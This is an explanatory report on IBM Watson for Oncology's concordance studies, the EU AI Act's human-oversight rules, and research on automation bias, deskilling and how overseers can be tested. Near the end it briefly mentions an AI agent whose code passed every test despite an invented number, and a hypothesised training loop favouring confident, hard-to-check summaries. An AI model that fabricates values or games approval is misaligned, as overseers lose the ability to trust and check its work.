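The main published evidence for Watson came from concordance studies, which measure how often its advice matches the decisions of a hospital's own doctors, usually a tumour board (a group of specialists who discuss each case). *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from India, Thailand and China. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for bowel cancer in Shanghai. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found much less agreement on stomach cancer in Qingdao. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) give a second Chinese result for lung cancer in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*.

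| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon and rectum | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% colon, 93% rectum | – |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79% | 66% and 97% (two studies) | 91% | 55% |

HealthExec reports that agreement with Watson in South Korea was more than 92% for lung cancer, but fell to 80% for stage 3 non-small cell cancers. In an unpublished Danish study covered by STAT's first investigation, agreement was about 33%.

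Differences between countries are hard to interpret because the hospitals selected different patients and IBM kept changing the software. The two Chinese results for lung cancer are further apart than the results of any two countries in the table. The low agreement on stomach cancer in China is easier to explain. Chinese and American doctors operate on it differently and follow different drug guidelines, whereas they treat colon cancer more similarly.

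Norden told his colleagues that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The usual definition of agreement was generous, because a match with an orange option counted as much as a match with a green one. Among the 1,738 patients for whom Zhou and colleagues had full details, the local team's choice was green for 55%, orange for 29% and red for 10%, and Watson did not offer it for the other 6%. Agreement was therefore 84% if orange counted and 55% if it did not. For lung cancer, the corresponding figures were 80% and 36%.

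Researchers could also leave out patients whom Watson did not cover. Tian and colleagues excluded 63 such patients. Counting them as disagreements would have lowered the agreement rate from 54.5% to 43%.

Some headline figures are also hard to reconcile with the details. Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time* describes a comparison of 638 breast cancer cases in India, with 80% agreement for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Since every patient belongs to one of these groups, the overall figure of 90% must be based on a different definition of agreement.

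### Why agreement does not show better outcomes

When Watson's recommendation matches the tumour board's, the patient gets the treatment they would have had anyway, so their chance of survival does not change. The hospital may save time, about eight minutes per case in one Chinese study. A concordance study counts any disagreement against Watson, even when Watson is right. It also counts a match as a success when Watson and the doctors both recommend an outdated treatment. Norden himself said that the Indian study was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right.

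Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to address this problem at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments patients had received, hid which was which, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge them. IBM funded the study and employed some of its authors. Of 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the hospital's in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. In one case, the panel rejected Watson's choice of bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, partly because of the risk of bleeding.

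Hiding the source of each treatment prevented the panel from knowingly favouring its colleagues. But the panel still judged Watson by the hospital's own practices, because it defined "acceptable" as complying with them. It also did not review the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical, so if Watson and the hospital had made the same mistake, the study would have counted both treatments as acceptable.

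Tian and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Watson did not influence their care, because the researchers entered the cases afterwards. Early cancers were more common in the matching group, where 27 of 128 patients were in stage I or II, compared with 9 of the 107 others. The difference in survival remained after adjustment for stage, but doctors may choose unusual treatments for patients who are sicker in ways not recorded in the data.

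Another reason to doubt that following Watson would have helped is that 55 of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match received SOX, a combination of the drugs S-1 and oxaliplatin that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that SOX is similarly safe and effective. If so, these patients' treatment did not match because Watson's list had a gap, and the mismatch does not explain why they died sooner.

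A better study would compare patients whose doctors used Watson with patients whose doctors did not. Norden publicly dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, comparing such a trial to one of parachutes. Inside the company, he warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". The closest result that Suwanvecho and colleagues cite comes from a tumour board for high-risk breast cancer. The board changed 5% of its decisions after using Watson, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. That suggests a real benefit, though following guidelines more often does not necessarily mean that patients live longer.

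### What colleagues at one hospital have in common

Doctors at the same hospital can disagree about individual patients, as the Glasgow consultants did, and still share habits that none of them would think to question. They learn from each other, treat similar patients and prescribe from the same range of drugs.

An oncologist in New York had little reason to suggest SOX, because American doctors normally use other drugs for stomach cancer. The patients differ too. Zhou and colleagues report that a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug, occurs in about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America and more than 50% in China. Watson recommended trastuzumab for a common type of breast cancer, but many Chinese patients could not afford it and had to start with chemotherapy. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson recommended most often for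 breast cancer.

A few omitted treatments accounted for much of the disagreement. Adding SOX alone would have raised agreement in Qingdao from 54.5% to 77.9%. In the Chinese lung cancer study with the lower result, adding two local alternatives would have raised it from 65.8% to 93.2%. Disagreements caused by one doctor's occasional slips would probably have been scattered across many treatments.

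More colleagues from New York would have done little to fill these gaps, but one oncologist from Qingdao might have noticed the missing combination at the first training session. Suppose that in 10% of cases a hospital's habits lead all its doctors to a treatment that doesn't suit patients abroad, and that each doctor independently makes a mistake in 10% of the remaining cases. One doctor's advice would be unsuitable in 19% of cases. A majority vote of three doctors would reduce this to about 12.5%, but adding more colleagues could never bring it below 10%.

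The checks before release had the same weakness. IBM told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the system, so the hospital that supplied the answers also approved them. IBM later brought in international advisers and let hospitals add local treatments. This made the advice better suited to each hospital but less useful to specialists. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, said his doctors saw no point in having Watson repeat what they had just taught it.

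Chen found the adapted system much more valuable at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, where his company was the majority owner. The hospital had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Patients there may well have received better care than a generalist could have given them alone, though no published outcomes confirm it. But Memorial Sloan Kettering responded to safety concerns by saying that the treating physician makes the final decision, and a physician in a hospital without an oncologist was the least likely to recognise a bad recommendation.

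### How the product ended

IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology in 2020, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, which summarises a *New York Times* article. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The sale did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The business Francisco Partners bought is now called Merative.

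Relying on one hospital was only part of the trouble. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, reports that current and former IBM insiders blamed a leadership drawn from sales and services. They thought people with product-building experience might have realised that Watson was a limited technology designed for a quiz show. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, and those that did not link Watson to their medical records had to type in the details. The doctors in New York also struggled to keep the advice up to date. In Denmark, however, oncologists dropped the project after finding that they rarely agreed with Watson, and the director of their centre told IBM that Watson put too much weight on American studies.

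## What EU law asks of human overseers, and whether experts can do it

Memorial Sloan Kettering answered concerns about Watson's safety by pointing out that the treating physician makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar arrangement a legal duty. AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must have human overseers who can understand, override and stop them. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026, postponed the main oversight duties but did not change them.

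### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces). The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one for medical devices. AI in products under these laws is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment, which would normally include a program that diagnoses skin cancer. The duties for this group apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers chose these later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

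Systems already on sale before the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A company that sold the first copy of a classifier before that date can therefore keep selling the same design, and the exemption also covers the organisations that use it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private clinic could use an older program for much longer without these duties ever applying.

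The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit parts of the Act there, including the rules on data and on designing systems for oversight, but not the duty of a hospital or other user to appoint competent overseers.

### What developers must do about their data

Article 10 regulates much of the work that domain experts do during development. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to have suitable practices for making design choices, labelling data and stating what they assume the data measure. They must also look for harmful biases and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must reflect the setting where people will use the system.

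Much of this is hard to do without someone who knows the subject. It took a clinician to point out that a chest drain could give away the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. A team training an AI cancer adviser at one New York hospital for use in Europe would need to know which European treatments the hospital's doctors never prescribe.

However, Article 10 does not require a domain expert, a second labeller or any measurement of agreement. The phrase "free of errors" is difficult to apply when experts disagree. The 11 consultants in Glasgow gave the same 60 records very different labels, and nobody could establish whose labels were wrong. A developer might carefully document one consultant's labels and never learn how unusual they were. For systems that involve no model training, Article 10's requirements cover only the test data, so an expert's handwritten rules would not have to meet them.

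Checking for bias can require sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnic origin. A new Article 4a in the amended Act allows developers to use such data under strict conditions. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

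The article lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples here are for a model that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Know that it misses about a third of cases without a chest drain, and notice if it starts to miss more |
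| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Look at an X-ray just as carefully after the model has found nothing |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of disease |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Diagnose a collapsed lung that the model missed |
| Intervene or bring the system safely to a halt | Switch the model off after a software fault and read the X-rays without it |

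The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, they must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

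These duties are mostly about giving people the means to oversee a system. An overseer must remain aware of automation bias, which is easier than resisting it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or requires anyone to measure that share. In a column for The Next Web, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with the requirement or enforce it. The enforcement complaint goes too far, because the Act requires member states to set penalties for any infringement. The compliance complaint is stronger, although the amendment adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

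The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the amendment, they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level. This makes the wording of Article 26 more important. A hospital can meet the general duty with a modest course for all its staff, but Article 26 still requires it to make sure that its overseers have the training they need.

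### Whether guidance during development counts

Article 14 requires oversight by people who can monitor and override a system while others are using it. A domain expert does not provide this oversight just by guiding the system's development. A dermatologist who labelled the images, set the penalties and approved the final model could not override a diagnosis the model made two years later in someone else's clinic.

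The expert's work can still make later oversight possible. A radiologist on the development team can say which failures a colleague would need to know about, whether a warning makes sense, and when in a busy shift someone could realistically question the model's output. This counts towards the provider's duty to design for oversight. Mistakes at this stage make the overseer's job harder. For example, the Aachen agent's user guide gave contradictory advice on the threshold, so an overseer who relied on it could have misunderstood which errors to expect.

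Article 2(8) largely excludes development from the Act until somebody markets the system or puts it into service, but the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). A hospital can therefore try out models on old records without appointing an overseer, but if it later puts a model into service as a high-risk system, the data and design must meet the Act's requirements.

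The same person can guide development and later become the overseer, if the deployer gives them the role and they have the competence, training and authority for it. They would know the system's limits unusually well, but if the model learned from their labels, they may make the same mistakes. Article 26 does not rule out this arrangement, but a hospital that wants an independent check should choose somebody else.

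### Two people to confirm a match

For one kind of system, remote biometric identification, the Act requires more than one person's judgement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A match needs careful checking because most matches can be false even when the system rarely flags innocent people. Suppose a stadium scans 10,000 visitors for banned fans, and the system wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 1,000. It will flag about 10 innocent people. If it also correctly flags one banned fan, about 10 of the 11 alerts will be wrong.

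If two checkers would each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would confirm only 1%. The benefit is smaller if some people look so much like a banned fan that every checker is fooled. If those people account for 5% of false matches, and each checker would wrongly confirm 10% of the rest, with unrelated mistakes, both would wrongly confirm about 6% of all false matches. The word "separately" matters too, for the same reason that a second labeller should not see the first one's answers.

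The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can do great harm. Police still face other limits under Article 26. When they use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation from a court or similar authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. However, a judge who authorises a search does not check whether the system has found the right person.

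The Act has no such rule for medical diagnosis, where a mistake can be just as serious. Requiring two doctors to check every result would take up much of the time an AI system is supposed to save.

### Whether trained doctors notice bad advice

The oversight rules work only if competent people notice when a system is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained physicians do so in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

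The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians had formal authority to disagree with the advice, but this did not protect them from its errors.

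The trial was small, and diagnosing written cases against the clock is different from treating patients. It had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough. Errors were frequent, which made the test easier than real oversight in one respect, since a doctor has less reason to suspect a recommendation after seeing 200 correct ones in a row.

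People also trust algorithms too little. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) cites studies in which people preferred human forecasts to more accurate ones from an algorithm. An overseer with this habit will override correct answers, which can do more harm than the oversight does good.

Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The overseer corrects 70% of these errors, which is 35 cases, but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct answers, which is about 48. The patients would have been better off without the overseer. If p is the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects and f the share of correct answers that the overseer spoils, oversight reduces the number of errors only when

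p × c > (1 − p) × f

In this example, f has to be below about 3.7%. For a system that is wrong in only 1% of cases, f has to be below 0.7%, so the overseer must be more selective as the system improves. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an overseer who prevents a few very serious errors may be worthwhile even if the total number of errors rises.

### Whether skills survive the arrival of AI

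An overseer who could spot errors when a system arrived may lose some of that ability by using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

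The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If loss of skill caused the whole drop, doctors working without AI were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, so a lack of basic competence does not explain the result.

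The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI and had no comparison group of centres that continued without it. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier, with about 1,380 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, including those that used it, compared with 795 before, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the doctors' skills had fallen so far that AI could not make up for the loss, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the lower rate.

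The study is therefore a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it does not prove that AI made them worse. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would grow, level off or disappear as doctors got used to working both with and without AI.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the idea behind the study as an "irony of automation", in which a more capable automated system leaves its operator with less practice and less awareness of what is happening, and so least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents that carry out long tasks, and summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

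Part of their argument is that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of plans and actions, and judge whether each request for approval is safe. After many requests, people stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Nguyen's cosmology program also passed every test despite containing an invented number, which he caught only by asking what it meant.

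Skill and authority do not ensure that a supervisor acts in time, either. Nguyen had both, and his agent still spent 33 sessions working in the wrong design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a good case that an expert's ability to oversee an agent could decline, but it does not establish how fast or how far. It is a position paper and draws on studies of varying strength, including programmers' own accounts of losing concentration.

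### When the overseer takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them, so oversight policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). For example, a welfare office might buy an unreliable fraud-detection program and answer critics by saying that a caseworker reviews every decision. If the caseworker rarely notices mistakes, the review does little to protect claimants but still helps the office defend the program.

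Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may look careless, even if the hospital allowed only two minutes per patient and the program gave no indication that the recommendation was uncertain. Memorial Sloan Kettering put responsibility on the treating physician in this way in its reply about Watson.

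Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the systems worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next version harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not report observing it.

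People who supply feedback may also hand the work to AI. McClune, citing 404 Media, writes that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A few dismissals don't show how common this is, but a company that pays for human judgement cannot assume that people are doing the work themselves.

Green's preferred remedy is to shift the main responsibility from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved the plan. The AI Act already includes some institutional control, since providers must meet data requirements and go through a conformity assessment. Article 14 treats human oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain after these measures. This answers part of Green's objection,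 because a provider may not sell a badly made high-risk system just because somebody will be overseeing it. His demand for evidence is not fully met, because no rule in Articles 14 or 26 requires a test of whether the oversight helps.

### How oversight could be made to work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from giving people an impossible job. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have rigorous training, regular reviews and enough independence to challenge a system's output. They also match the type of oversight to the risk, so a person reviews decisions in high-stakes medicine but only monitors routine, low-risk processing. This puts scarce attention where mistakes do the most harm, but it does not show that the reviewer will notice those mistakes.

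Some of the better evidence concerns interface design. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Designs that forced participants to think for themselves, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might reject the safest one. The participants were not experts doing their own jobs, and a busy doctor might find ways around the extra step.

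Mitchell and colleagues recommend, among many other measures, that people record their own view first. They propose asking for approval of a complete piece of work instead of interrupting for every action, enforcing breaks, moving people between tasks, and having experts regularly work without AI to keep their skills. An endoscopy department could schedule some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, which would also show whether the decline in Poland occurs elsewhere. The paper recommends that overseers not gain from approving a system's output and that employers drop productivity targets that penalize careful checking.

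The most useful proposal may be to measure how many errors an overseer catches. A deployer can do this by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer finds. Real errors are a poor guide because nobody has a complete list of the ones that were missed. If a radiologist caught 18 of 30 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. With 100 planted errors and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. The deployer should also plant correct but surprising answers, to measure how often the radiologist wrongly overrides the system.

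Planted errors have drawbacks. Somebody has to make sure that none of them affects a patient, and an overseer who expects them may be more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measure instead of the oversight. A hospital could reduce the surveillance risk by using the results only to decide on breaks, training and staffing.

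They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it is working. This difference is real but does not settle whether people will adapt, which regular measurement would help to establish. Better explanations and logs might also help, although Mitchell and colleagues point out that people seldom study explanations in detail and that the explanations can be wrong.

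Besides teaching overseers to spot wrong answers, training could help them question whether an organisation should use a system at all. One example is the "moral exercises" that Crafa and Scantamburlo ran in 2024 with a company, a group of researchers and university students. Participants read about an AI application, privately wrote down the risk they considered most critical and a recommendation, then read these aloud while the others listened without commenting. Writing first makes it less likely that the most senior person's opinion will decide the outcome. But participants do not check individual outputs, so the exercise cannot replace practice at finding errors.

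None of these measures helps where the necessary expertise is missing, as it was at the Mongolian hospital that relied on Watson. Under Article 26, a European clinic in the same position would need a specialist as overseer, not a general doctor. The specialist might review cases remotely for several clinics, but would need enough time on each case to be able to disagree with the system's recommendation.
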